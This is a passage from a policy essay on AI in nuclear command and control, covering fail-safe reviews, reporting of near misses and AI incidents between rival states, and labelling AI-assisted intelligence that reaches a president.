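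The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to look for such problems through fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic examinations of how an accident, a mistake or an unauthorised person could lead to nuclear use. The United States carried one out in 2022, according to Su and colleagues. Past reviewers could assume that systems mostly behaved as designed and that engineers could test them adequately. The Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that either assumption holds for AI.

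A review of the whole chain can find faults that no single owner would notice. Hays explains that responsibility for American NC3 is still divided among several organisations. One office might design its software to hand over to a second office's system when a link fails, while the second office designs its system to hand over to the first. Each program could pass its own tests, and the fault would appear only when someone cut the link between them.

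Reviewers would be hard to find, since few people understand both advanced AI and nuclear operations. Each review would also cover only the software in use at the time. If a government held a review every five years and updated its software every month, it would release about 60 versions between reviews. Because the findings would be secret, they would do little to reassure a rival.

### Who reports an accident, and how soon?

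Suppose the heat-reading program reports four missiles, and an officer finds within a minute that they are forest fires. No one is hurt and no forces move. False alarms caught this early are the most useful events to study, but they are also the easiest to leave out of a report.

Congress could require a report to an investigator outside the programme within 48 hours of discovery. The deadline would run from discovery because a military may not learn for days what its software did. The repository in the Senate committee's bill would collect near misses, but only for autonomous weapons. Civil aviation offers a model for getting people to report. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them, and the regulator generally does not use those reports against them.

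Reports to other countries need a shorter deadline, because 48 hours is far too long if a rival could mistake an accident for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union addressed part of this problem in 1971 by agreeing to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. But the duty to report interference falls on the state that detects it, so the owner of a stray AI agent would not have to report anything.

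Jiang has proposed a military hotline between the United States and China for AI incidents, and Su and colleagues think India and Pakistan could use one too. The US-Chinese incident channel announced in September could serve as the hotline Jiang proposed if it covered military accidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the arrangement has no enforcement or verification, and judges it as a confidence-building measure rather than as arms control. A report might come too late if a government first had to debate whether to send it, so officials would need to agree in advance which events they must report without further approval.

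In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) also proposes that states should report regularly to a standing group of government experts on which AI tools they use in nuclear command and how they limit the risks. He calls for independent audits as well. Governments will object that describing their safeguards would help an enemy get around them. They could report the type of failure and the remedy without naming the system, though other states would then learn less.

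### Marking what AI has touched

AI outputs from conventional, cyber and space systems can reach a president even if no one in nuclear command has tested the software. Under the disclosure Shanahan wants, the president would learn that AI was involved, but not how much to trust it. A useful label would list the task the software was approved for, its version, its test record, the original sensors and sources, and whether a person had checked the evidence.

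The list of sources may matter most, because it can show whether warnings are independent. A briefing might contain a satellite alert, a cyber report of unusual activity in an enemy's command network, and an intelligence summary that predicts an attack. If the labels show that a language model wrote the summary from the other two, the president has only two independent warnings, or one if the cyber report also relied on the satellite alert.

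Labels that mark reports as AI-assisted can get lost as the reports pass between computer systems. If a report passes through five systems and each drops the label 2% of the time, the label has about a 90% chance of surviving (0.98 to the power of 5). Of 40 AI-assisted reports used in a briefing, about four would arrive unlabeled and could be mistaken for human work. Doctrine should therefore treat a missing label as "origin unknown", and officers should check such reports before passing them on.

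Older systems may have no field for a label, and replacing them would be expensive. The more basic objection is that AI will soon be used in almost everything, so every page would carry a warning and nobody would read it. The Joint Chiefs and the Director of National Intelligence could limit prominent labels to outputs that no person has checked against the original evidence, or that share a source with something else in the briefing. The rest of the record could stay in the file for investigators.

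Labelling also can't cover material that outsiders produce. Su and colleagues point to the faked videos and disinformation that spread during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. An enemy who forged a video of missile launchers leaving their base would not label it, so officials would still have to confirm its source before showing it to a president.
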